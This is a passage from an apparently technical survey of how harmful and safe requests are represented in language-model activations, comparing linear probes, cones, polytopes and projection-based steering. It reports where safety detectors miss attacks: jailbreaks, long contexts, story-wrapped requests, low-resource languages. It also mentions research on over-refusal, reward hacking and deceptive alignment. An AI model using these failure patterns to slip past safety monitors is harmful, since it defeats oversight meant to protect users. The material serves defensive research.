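The researchers did not compare two planes with one, which would have tested convexity more directly. The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so it could not be used to select fewer than two planes, and the search with random starting directions also began at two. If one plane would do as well, each kind of harm occupies a half-space of feature space, which is convex, but if two are necessary, it occupies a union of two half-spaces, which is nonconvex unless one contains the other. Two planes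 were sometimes too few in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, where the classifier for child abuse scored 83% with two planes from the autoencoder method and 93% with five that started from random directions.

The safe polytope happens to be convex in activation space at the start of training. Each starting direction is the average of a cluster of encoded examples, and ReLU features are never negative, so all the weights start at zero or above, which makes the safe polytope convex by the proof above. Training can then make some weights negative, because their sign is not constrained.

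### Do cones fit better than flat boundaries?

To compare shapes, Uehara and colleagues also trained one classifier of each kind on all the categories together, with 36 constraints and about 268,000 examples. The results on roughly 29,000 test examples were:

| Shape of each constraint | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half-space (polytope) | 94.0% |
| Cylinder | 95.0% |
| Cone, with axis and aperture trained in separate phases | 95.3% |
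| Cone, trained in one phase | 95.6% |

The researchers attribute the polytope's low score to the uneven scale of its constraint vectors, which is unrelated to the polytope's shape. The vectors' lengths ranged from 4.9 to 17.3, while the cones and cylinders used vectors of length one.

The cylinder results support that explanation. In the cylinder model, a safe activation must lie outside each cylinder's radius but between the planes at its two ends. During training, 27 of the 36 radii shrank to exactly zero, which leaves only the planes for those cylinders. An intersection of slabs between parallel planes is a polytope, so the cylinder classifier is mostly a polytope with vectors of equal length. It closes 1.0 of the 1.6 percentage points between the polytope and the best cone, and the cone's shape might explain the remaining 0.6 or so.

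The cone and the polytope differ even less when each category has its own classifier. When both shapes used the autoencoder's starting directions, the cone was more accurate in five categories and the polytope in five, with two ties. The cone's average advantage was about 0.1 percentage points. Its largest gain was for child abuse, where it scored 97.4% against the polytope's 95.7%. The cone's reported "wins" in 12 of 13 categories come from comparing two ways of choosing its starting axis, not cones with polytopes.

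The learned apertures were about 50° for child abuse and self-harm and 70° to 90° for most other categories. A half-space contains half of all directions from a point on its boundary, but in 16,384 dimensions a cone with an aperture of 80° contains almost none of them, because most random directions are within half a degree of perpendicular to any given axis. It is therefore misleading to describe the wide cones as close to half-spaces, as Uehara and colleagues do. Encoded activations are not random, so how flat a cone is in practice depends on where those activations lie.

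Cones tended to help more in categories whose unsafe examples pointed in similar directions, but this correlation, based on 13 categories, was clear only in the version of the model without instruction training. All of these results come from English examples in BeaverTails, with training and test data from the same source and no adversarial prompts. On that data, cones and flat boundaries perform too similarly to show which side is convex.

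### Why overlapping subspaces can still have separable regions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs". They measured whether harmful and harmless activations vary along the same directions, not whether a hyperplane can separate the two sets, so their result does not contradict the linear probes that detect harmful text.

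They collected activations for 5,000 mathematics problems and for 5,000 harmful prompts from each of two collections. For each set, they found the smallest subspace that accounts for a chosen share of the activations' total squared length. They then compared pairs of subspaces with the measure

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, l)

where the k columns of Q and the l columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between the columns of Q and those of R. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical.

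All the pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the two harmful collections sometimes overlapped no more with each other than with the mathematics problems. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that models have no distinct subspace for harmful content.

A linear classifier can be perfect even when the two subspaces overlap completely. For example, two harmful activations could lie at (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and two harmless ones at (5, −1) and (−5, −1). In each pair, the horizontal direction accounts for 50 of the 52 units of squared length, or 96%. If each subspace must capture at least 90% of the squared length, both are the horizontal axis. If each must capture 100%, both are the whole plane. The overlap is 1 in either case, yet the horizontal line through the origin separates the harmful activations from the harmless ones without error.

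The harmful and harmless subspaces can also have zero overlap when the activations aren't linearly separable. Suppose the harmful activations are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the harmless ones are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The subspaces are perpendicular, so their overlap is 0. But both pairs have their midpoint at the origin, so their convex hulls intersect and no line separates them. A probe uses a threshold and the side of the origin a point is on, neither of which a subspace records. The direction the probe relies on can also account for a tiny share of an activation's length, with topic and grammar accounting for most of the rest.

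Ponkshe and colleagues also studied how training changes a model's weights. They found that the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most were important for learning both mathematics and harmful behaviour, and that removing these directions from later training weakened both. This is a serious problem for methods that try to preserve safety by protecting such directions. But these experiments don't bear on the shape of the harmful region, because requests are represented in activation space, not weight space.

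In an appendix, the researchers say that their findings are compatible with the success of steering. They reject the claim that a model has a small, stable subspace that encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting anything else. A linear detector works just as well if its direction also carries other information. Shared directions are a bigger problem for methods that move activations, such as the Safety Polytope's correction step, because the same change can affect useful abilities.

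## Whether one boundary holds across wording, context and policy

Uehara and colleagues tested their cones and polytopes on exchanges from the same collection as the training examples. Users of a deployed model word their requests differently, write in other languages and fall under other policies. Even if harmful requests occupy a half-space, training still has to find its boundary. Probes often do badly on new data, and in most published cases a boundary in the wrong place would explain the errors as well as a harmful region in several pieces would.

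### Probes that learned wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear classifiers on the last token's activation in seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of ordinary prompts. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

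The classifiers did much worse on collections they had not been trained on. They still correctly labelled 79–95% of the ordinary prompts in the Dolly collection harmless, but they caught at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. One classifier for Llama-3.1-70B caught about one harmful prompt in 200. Most of the errors were missed harmful prompts, because the classifiers labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, whatever their content.

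To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with naive Bayes, a method that only counts words and short phrases. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100% on held-out prompts from the training collections, usually above 95%. Wording alone is therefore enough to tell these collections apart, although this does not show that the probes relied on it.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Single words mattered too, since the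 probes also flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. A small neural network made the same mistakes on the harmless versions as the linear classifier, so the flat boundary was probably not the main problem. Reading the first or middle layer instead of the last didn't solve it either. Yet when the researchers asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96% of the prompts in each of four collections, so they could evidently make the distinction that the probes had missed.

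### Why a failed probe does not prove fragmentation

A probe can make all of these mistakes even if the harmful region is a half-space. Let x measure how closely a prompt's wording resembles that of a typical harmful prompt, and let y measure how harmful its content is. Suppose a prompt is harmful exactly when y is above 0.5. In the training data, the harmless prompts are at (0, 0) and the harmful ones at (3, 1), so wording and harm always change together. A linear support vector machine, the kind of classifier Wang and colleagues used, puts the boundary as far as possible from both groups, which gives the score 3x + y − 5.

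| Request | Position | Score | Probe's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, harmless | (0, 0) | −5 | harmless | harmless |
| Training, harmful | (3, 1) | 5 | harmful | harmful |
| New, harmless content in typical harmful wording | (3, 0) | 4 | harmful | harmless |
| New, harmful content in plain wording | (0, 1) | −4 | harmless | harmful |

The probe classifies its training data perfectly but gets both new requests wrong, because harm predicted the labels no better than wording did in the original data. A probe with the score y − 0.5 would classify all four requests correctly. The same training procedure finds this boundary, at y = 0.5, if the new requests are added to the training data with their correct labels.

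If a probe's accuracy drops on new data, a different hyperplane might still separate the two classes. A researcher who suspects that one of the regions is in separate pieces should therefore pool the old and new collections and train a new probe. If it does well on held-out prompts from every collection, the old boundary was in the wrong place. If no hyperplane fits even the pooled training prompts, at least one of the two regions is nonconvex, unless some labels are wrong. The pool has to be large, because by Cover's theorem a hyperplane can fit almost any labelling of fewer than about 8,000 points in 4,096 dimensions.

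Better training data helps up to a point. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which has alarming words in both its safe and its unsafe prompts. The probes reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text's words or length, so they had learned more than vocabulary. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. On OR-Bench, which other people wrote by another method, the same probes scored only 0.669 to 0.840, and the text classifier scored 0.640. Controlling for alarming words removed one misleading pattern, but presumably not all of them.

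Where the researcher reads the activation can matter as much as the training data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it as malicious or benign. They read the activation at the end of this instruction, then deleted the instruction from the model's memory so that it could not affect the reply. They used 13 collections and never tested the probe on a collection it was trained on.

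Without the instruction, the directions for malicious prompts from different sources were scattered in Gemma-4-12B, and the AUC on an unseen source was 0.74. With the instruction, the directions lined up and the AUC rose to 0.93. A researcher who looked only at the usual position might have concluded that each source had its own harmful region. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the AUC on unseen sources was already 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction.

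The average benefit across collections was much smaller, at nearly 0.04 for Llama, 0.03 for Gemma and less than 0.01 for Qwen. Asking the model to sort messages into classes named only "A" and "B" worked about as well as naming the real classes. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe measures harmfulness. The result shows that one boundary can work across many collections, but it remains uncertain which concept that boundary represents.

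### Detectors that held up better

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their detectors for cyberattack requests only on short prompts and conversations. The tests also included requests surrounded by an average of more than 900,000 tokens of computer code, publicly known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The table gives the percentage of attacks each detector missed and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless security questions it flagged.

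| Detector | Short | Very long | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as stories | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 11.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 10.1 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 7.0 |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 6.7 |
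| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it uses an average over all the tokens. If a harmful request takes up 90 of 900,000 tokens and the rest are code, the average activation lies on the segment from the code's average to the request's average, one ten-thousandth of the way along. This is almost the same vector as for the code alone, so the failure is not evidence about the shape of the harmful region at the request's own tokens.

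An attention probe learns how heavily to weight each token. The one tested here first passes each activation through a small network, so its boundary can be curved. Trained on short prompts, it missed 88% of the long attacks, but with long prompts in its training data it missed 1.3%. So a classifier of this form can handle long prompts, but training on short ones did not find the right weights. Adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling attention probe avoids that expense by averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest result, so that harmless code elsewhere in the prompt does not dilute the score of a short attack.

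None of these detectors dealt well with attacks disguised as stories. The disguised requests may lie in a separate region, or the training data may again have led to a poor boundary. Kramár and colleagues did not train on such attacks, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is better evidence for a flat boundary, because it is linear. It joins the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and takes a weighted sum of its entries. Anthropic tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included no exchanges from these people. With a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built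 from a complete language model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic also ran a probe of this kind on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05% of queries. A half-space can thus work well against unfamiliar attackers when the forbidden subject is narrow and the policy is fixed. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, and an imprecise boundary would matter most for these requests.

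The detector in *LLM Safety From Within* covers many more kinds of harm. Jiao and colleagues trained it on seven collections and measured F1, a score that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Using the activations of Qwen3-4B, it averaged 86.7 on held-out text from those collections, compared with 83.4 for a version of Qwen3-4B that the model's makers had fine-tuned to detect harm. It also did better than such fine-tuned models on a collection of other models' reasoning that it had not been trained on, by an average of 11.2% for the 8-billion-parameter versions. It could also detect harm in text that a model was still writing, although they had trained it on complete texts.

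This success is weaker evidence for a half-space than Anthropic's. The detector uses linear probes to select informative numbers from every layer, but then passes them to a neural network with a curved boundary. The best linear probe on a single layer of Qwen3-4B scored about 79, almost eight points below the detector. The gap could come from the curved boundary, the combination of layers or both, and no published test of the detector separates the two effects.

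All of these detectors had more varied training data than the probes of Wang and colleagues, which were each trained on one harmful and one ordinary collection. That probably explains much of the difference in their results.

### When permission depends on context

Every test so far used one fixed definition of harm. Permissibility also depends on context, and some policies are harder for a linear probe than others.

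Suppose an operator lets only licensed staff ask hazardous questions. Let x be 1 for a hazardous question and 0 for any other, and let y be 1 if the operator's instructions identify the user as licensed and 0 if they don't. Only (1, 0), a hazardous question from an unlicensed user, is forbidden. A probe with the score x − y − 0.5 gives that request 0.5, while the permitted combinations get −0.5 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and −1.5 at (0, 1). One flat boundary can separate forbidden from permitted requests here, even though the policy depends on context, because a licence always counts in favour of permission.

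That changes if context can reverse the verdict in either direction. Suppose that one model serves two deployments, a tax adviser that may answer only tax questions and a medical adviser that may answer only medical ones, and that users ask about nothing else. Now x is 0 for a tax question and 1 for a medical one, and y is 0 in the tax deployment and 1 in the medical one. Each deployment allows only what the other forbids:

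| Request | (x, y) | Verdict | Product xy | x + y − 2xy − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question to the tax adviser | (0, 0) | permitted | 0 | −0.5 |
| Medical question to the medical adviser | (1, 1) | permitted | 1 | −0.5 |
| Medical question to the tax adviser | (1, 0) | forbidden | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tax question to the medical adviser | (0, 1) | forbidden | 0 | 0.5 |

This pattern is an exclusive-or, because a request is forbidden when exactly one coordinate is 1. The permitted pair and the forbidden pair have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), so no line separates them and the two regions cannot both be convex.

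The last column shows that a flat boundary works once the product xy is available as a third coordinate, as in the example of autonomy and fairness. A single MLP unit can compute this product, because for these four requests xy equals ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three points. Each layer adds its output to the activation, so a linear probe could fail before the layer that computes xy and succeed after it.

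This may also help explain why Anthropic's probe did better with more layers. Suppose an early layer contains x and y, while a later one keeps only xy. Neither layer alone is enough for a linear probe. At the later layer, the permitted request (0, 0) has the same product as both forbidden ones. A linear probe that reads both layers has all three coordinates and can use the score in the table.

Adding deployments need not make the boundary more complicated. If the model compares each request with its operator's instructions and represents the result on a single scale from "allowed" to "forbidden", one threshold on that scale could work for any number of policies. None of the detectors above was tested on the same request under different policies, so their results don't show whether models do this.

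Harmful prompts may be easier to separate from similar harmless ones in later layers. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, looked for the layer where a linear probe best separates harmful from harmless English prompts. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the best layer was the 13th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and the third of 32 in Aya-Expanse-8B. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the best layers were the 23rd and the 20th, respectively. The later layers may have flattened a curved boundary, as in the example of the two advisers, or added information that the earlier layers lacked.

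### Over-refusal varies with the task

Mistaken refusals also depend on context. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave models harmless tasks that involved alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Llama-3.1-8B refused 37% of these benign requests when the task was translation and 28% when it was sentiment analysis, but fewer than 2% when it was labeling parts of speech or shuffling words.

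For each task, the researchers computed a direction from the answered prompts to the refused ones. They did this separately for mistaken refusals and for correct refusals of harmful requests, and measured how much of each set of directions a single direction could account for:

| Model | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
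| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Correct refusals therefore look much the same across tasks. Mistaken refusals need more directions to describe them, but Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is large only in Llama. Even in Llama, the six directions for mistaken refusals overlap a good deal, since a single direction accounts for 46.9% of them. It could account for only a sixth, or about 17%, if the six were equally long and all perpendicular to each other.

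In Llama's middle layers, prompts grouped mainly by task. Wrongly refused translation requests clustered with other translation requests rather than with refused harmful ones. The separation between tasks reached 0.45 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters, while the separation between refused and answered prompts within a task never exceeded 0.17.

One flat boundary can separate wrongly refused prompts from answered ones in every task, even if the direction from answered to refused differs between tasks. Suppose the answered prompts are at (0, 0, 0) for translation and (0, 0, 10) for sentiment analysis, where the third coordinate represents the task. If the wrongly refused prompts are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 10), the two directions are perpendicular, but the score x + y − 0.5 separates refused from answered prompts in both tasks. If the refused sentiment prompt is at (−1, 0,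 10) instead, the directions are opposite. The refused pair and the answered pair then have the same midpoint, (0, 0, 5), so no hyperplane separates them. The angles between the tasks' directions would therefore be more informative than the number of directions needed.

Removing the direction for correct refusals from Llama's activations cut mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, but it cut correct ones even more, from 65% to 20%. A method that took the task into account eliminated the mistaken refusals and left correct refusals at 30%. This comparison used only 48 mistaken refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis.

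### The same boundary in other languages

Models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models still represent the harm in these languages but fail to act on it. Balani and Panda report that a direction taken from high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in low-resource ones, although refusals fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Resetting the threshold with a few examples from the new language restored many refusals. If these results hold, the boundary keeps its orientation across languages and only needs to shift.

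Balani and Panda object that the harmless prompts in these tests were too easy. They trained a probe on English prompts alone and applied it to translations into nine languages, once with ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts and once with XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones. The AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that look harmful |
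|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French, Spanish, Mandarin | 0.999–1.000 | 0.964–0.993 |
| Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931–0.981 |
| Telugu, Swahili, Amharic | 0.977–0.998 | 0.561–0.791 |

Aya-Expanse-8B showed the same pattern. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In Amharic, the order was only slightly better than random.

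Poor translation could be part of the reason. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured their overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same overlap, yet AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. But overlap is a crude measure, since a translation can preserve most of a sentence and lose the one word that makes it harmless. Another possible cause is that models split words in some languages into many more tokens. After Balani and Panda controlled for both factors, the amount of training data no longer had a statistically significant effect, though nine languages are too few for a firm conclusion.

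A probe trained only on English can also fail because its boundary is wrong for other languages, even if a different hyperplane would work for all of them. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) trained a separate probe for each language, and these stayed accurate except in the languages with the least data. Those exceptions suggest a loss of information, which changing the boundary's shape could not fix. For the other languages, the next step would be to train one linear probe on all of them together and test it on harmless prompts that look harmful.

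### Before reasoning and before the answer

The boundary can also change while the model works on a single request. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) compared three models' activations just before reasoning and just before the final answer. At each layer, they measured the average cosine similarity between the activations of a harmful and a harmless prompt. In the deeper layers, the similarity was much lower before the answer than before reasoning, so the two kinds of prompt had moved further apart.

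Zhou and colleagues suggest that training causes this, because it usually rewards a safe answer and ignores the reasoning before it. A simpler possibility is that a probe at the start of the answer detects the model's stated conclusion instead of the harmfulness of the request, since by then the model has often written that the request is harmful or that it should refuse.

A high cosine before reasoning doesn't mean a linear probe would fail at that stage. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, yet the horizontal axis separates them. The measurements show that the gap between harmful and harmless prompts grows relative to what their activations have in common, but they don't show whether the harmful or harmless region is convex, before or after reasoning.

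The labels can also change between the stages. Automated judges assessed one of the models, a version of Llama 3 trained to reason, on a standard set of harmful prompts. In 24% of cases, they rated its reasoning unsafe and its answer safe, or the reverse. A researcher who labels prompts by the model's behaviour would therefore get a different region if they judged the reasoning instead of the answer.

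## What projection-based safety methods need from the shape of a region

A detector with a misplaced boundary mislabels some requests. A method that edits activations also relies on the region's shape to determine where to move an activation classified as harmful, usually to the nearest point of a safe region. If that region is convex, the nearest point is unique and similar activations get similar corrections, whereas a nonconvex region can cause the activations of two nearly identical requests to be moved far apart.

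### How to move an activation

The simplest edit removes a direction. For a direction r of length one, the new activation is

h′ = h − (r·h)r

Removing the component along r = (1, 0) changes the activation (2, 1) to (0, 1). This edit moves every activation onto the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to r, so it changes the activations for harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Projection onto a half-space changes only the activations on the wrong side. If a positive score w·h + b counts as harmful, the nearest point on the safe side is

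h′ = h − max(0, w·h + b) w / |w|²

The earlier probe, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, gives the request at (2, 1) a score of 2. Since |w|² is 5, the correction subtracts 0.4 times (2, −1), which moves the request to (1.2, 1.4), where the score is zero. The request at (1, 3) scores −2 and stays where it is.

Activation addition, a common alternative, adds the same vector to every activation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) compares it with caps and floors, using p for an activation's component along a unit direction v. Adding s times v changes p to p + s, a cap at τ changes it to min(p, τ), and a floor at τ changes it to max(p, τ). Caps and floors are projections onto half-spaces, but addition is not, because it moves activations that were already safe and can leave a very harmful one outside the safe half-space.

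Projecting onto a polytope means finding the point x that minimises |x − h|² while meeting every constraint φ_k·x ≤ ξ_k. The answer has the form

h′ = h − λ₁φ₁ − … − λ_Kφ_K

where no λ_k is negative, and λ_k is zero unless h′ lies exactly on face k. Which faces matter depends on h, so a computer usually has to search for the λs. Suppose an activation is safe if x ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 0. The nearest safe point to (2, 1) is (0, 0), with both λs equal to 1. Correcting the two constraints in turn instead leads to (0, 1) and then to (−0.5, 0.5), which is safe but 2.55 from the start instead of 2.24.

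### What convexity guarantees

Let C be a nonempty convex set that includes its boundary. If two points p and q of C were both nearest to h, at distance d, their midpoint m would also belong to C, and

|h − m|² = d² − |p − q|²/4

which is less than d². The midpoint would then be nearer than either, which is a contradiction. So the nearest point is unique.

Convexity also stops corrections from moving two activations further apart. Write P(h) for the nearest point of C to h. The line from P(h) to h never makes an acute angle with a line from P(h) to another point of C, since otherwise a small step along the second line would lead closer to h. For two activations x and y, this gives

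(x − P(x))·(P(y) − P(x)) ≤ 0 and (y − P(y))·(P(x) − P(y)) ≤ 0

Adding the inequalities and rearranging leaves

|P(x) − P(y)|² ≤ (P(x) − P(y))·(x − y)

The right-hand side is at most |P(x) − P(y)| times |x − y|, so |P(x) − P(y)| ≤ |x − y|. If two paraphrases of a request have activations 0.1 apart, their corrected activations are at most 0.1 apart. The replies may still differ, because the layers after the correction are nonlinear.

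Which safe point is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that moves along some directions disturb more of what a model represents than moves along others. They measure the damage of moving an activation from h to x as (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ is a matrix computed from the model's activations on general text. Suppose a move along the first axis does nine times as much damage as an equal move along the second, and a point is safe if its two coordinates sum to at most 0. The least damaging correction then moves (1, 1) to (0.8, −0.8), whereas the nearest safe point by ordinary distance is (0, 0). Weighting distance this way is equivalent to stretching the space, which keeps convex sets convex. Both guarantees therefore still hold, the second for the weighted distance.

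### Where the nearest safe point jumps

The Bunt–Motzkin theorem is the converse of the uniqueness guarantee. If every point of a finite-dimensional space has exactly one nearest point in a closed, nonempty set, that set is convex. So if a closed safe region is nonconvex, some activations have at least two nearest safe points.

Suppose activations are single numbers and the safe set is |x| ≥ 1. Projection moves 0.01 to 1 and −0.01 to −1, so two activations that were 0.02 apart end up 2 apart. Because 0 is equally close to 1 and −1, the method has to choose between them arbitrarily. Both points are safe, so the jump isn't necessarily dangerous, but one user might get a refusal and another a helpful answer to almost the same question.

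Wrongly assuming that the safe region is convex can cause a worse failure. If the safe region is |x| ≥ 1, the smallest convex set that contains it is the whole line, so a method that fits a convex region around all the safe examples would treat every activation as safe and correct nothing.

How much this matters depends on where harmful activations lie. If the harmful region is a disc of radius 5 and everything outside it is safe, only the disc's centre has more than one nearest safe point. Projection moves activations 4.5 from the centre outwards by 0.5, which stretches the gaps between close neighbours by at most about 11%. Half a unit from the centre, gaps can grow tenfold. A method that corrects activations soon after they cross a smooth boundary may therefore avoid the problem. At an inward corner of the safe region, activations arbitrarily close to the boundary can have more than one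 nearest safe point, although the resulting jumps in the projection are small.

Some methods have a nonconvex target by design. Nguyen and colleagues preserve an activation's length and set its component along a chosen direction to a given value. In three dimensions, the points that meet both conditions form a circle. An activation that points exactly along the chosen direction is the same Euclidean distance from every point on that circle.

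### Harmful clusters with the same average as harmless requests

A method can also fail earlier, when a researcher looks for the direction to correct along. Suppose half of the harmful activations are at (2, 0), half are at (−2, 0), and the harmless ones are at the origin. The rule "harmful if |x| > 1" classifies all of them correctly. But the harmful activations also average to the origin, so the difference between the harmful and harmless averages is zero, and steering along it changes nothing.

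Linear erasure fails here for the same reason. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a method that *LEACE* (2023) introduced. It makes the smallest change that leaves activations with no covariance with a label such as "harmful". *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it in a form equivalent to

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ)

In this formula, μ is the average activation and Σ is now the covariance matrix of the activations. Reading from the right, Σ^(+1/2) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the direction that covaries with the label, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. If a share q of the activations is harmful, the covariance with the label is

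q(1 − q)(harmful average − harmless average)

When the averages coincide, this is zero. P is then zero as well, and h′ equals h.

After LEACE, no linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss, such as the logistic loss, can do better than one that ignores the activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score may still rank activations better than chance. For example, suppose every harmless activation is at 0, while three-quarters of the harmful ones are at 1 and the rest are at −3. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet if each activation's score is its value, a random harmful activation scores higher than a harmless one 75% of the time.

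In the example with clusters at (±2, 0), a linear edit would work if it removed the horizontal direction, because this would move every activation to the origin, where harmful and harmless requests have the same representation. A researcher could find this direction from the spread of the harmful activations rather than their average. If the harmful activations instead formed a ring around the harmless ones, removing any one direction would leave them spread out along the other.

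### A half-space for the Assistant persona

The most direct test of projection onto a half-space uses a direction for the model's persona, not for harm. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations of their replies. They subtracted the average for full role-play from the average for the model's usual manner and called the result the Assistant Axis.

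Their method, activation capping, replaces h with

h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If v has length one, this is the projection onto the half-space v·h ≥ τ. Although the method is called capping, it sets a floor in the terms above. Lu and colleagues set τ to the 25th percentile of v·h across 912,000 replies, which is about the average for the model's ordinary replies. They tested the method on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model another persona. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

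That figure comes from the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, and it compares the method only with the unmodified model. It shows that a half-space can be useful, but not that it works better than a curved region or a constant push would.

The half-space also doesn't match the region of safe behaviour. Activations at the Assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers, so that end seems mostly safe. But "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon persona gave more harmful answers, so no threshold on this axis can separate them. Capping therefore pulls the model out of harmless personas along with harmful ones. It keeps the model in a convex area that is mostly safe, but the whole safe region could have almost any shape.

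The threshold also depends on language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed the axis for Qwen in 31 languages. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two separate English runs. In all 30 other languages, the model's usual state fell below the English threshold, so an English cap would alter even ordinary replies. Languages with the least training data would be affected most. Each language may still need only a half-space, but with its own direction and threshold.

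### Correcting towards a polytope

Chen and colleagues' Safety Polytope flags an activation that breaks any of its learned constraints. It also has a correction step that, before each new token, searches for the closest activation whose encoded features meet every constraint. The convexity guarantees don't apply to this step, because the encoder can make the safe set nonconvex in activation space.

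Chen and colleagues also measure closeness by city-block distance, which can produce ties even for a half-space. If the safe side is x + y ≤ 1, the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and every point on the line segment between them are equally close to (1, 1). In practice, a few steps of approximate search determine where the activation goes.

The results were nevertheless strong. Chen and colleagues used nine kinds of attack from HarmBench, a standard collection of safety tests, and trained the polytope on the three that worked best against each model. The average share of attacks that succeeded fell in all three models:

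| Model | No defence | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Correcting flagged requests barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Using the polytope to refuse those requests instead reduced Ministral's accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5%. The polytope must therefore have flagged many harmless exam questions, but the corrections were mild enough to leave most answers intact.

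In the first of two comparisons that bear on shape, Chen and colleagues replaced the polytope with an ordinary neural network of equal size and kept the same correction procedure. The network classified activations more accurately but blocked fewer attacks. They attribute the polytope's advantage in blocking attacks to its geometry, but they trained the network with a different loss, which could also change where the correction moves activations.

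The other comparison removed the encoder, which makes the safe region a polytope in activation space and therefore convex. In Ministral, the average success rate of attacks was 51.5% without the encoder and 1.7% with it. Llama2 also became more vulnerable without the encoder, while Qwen2 did about equally well either way. The version with a guaranteed convex region was never clearly better and sometimes much worse. The encoder also adds parameters and a penalty that favours sparse features, so its benefit may not come from curvature alone.

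Defence improved quickly as Chen and colleagues increased the number of faces from 1, up to about 20 in Llama2 and 30 in the other models. A single face was not enough, but extra faces add parameters.

### Leaving harmless requests alone

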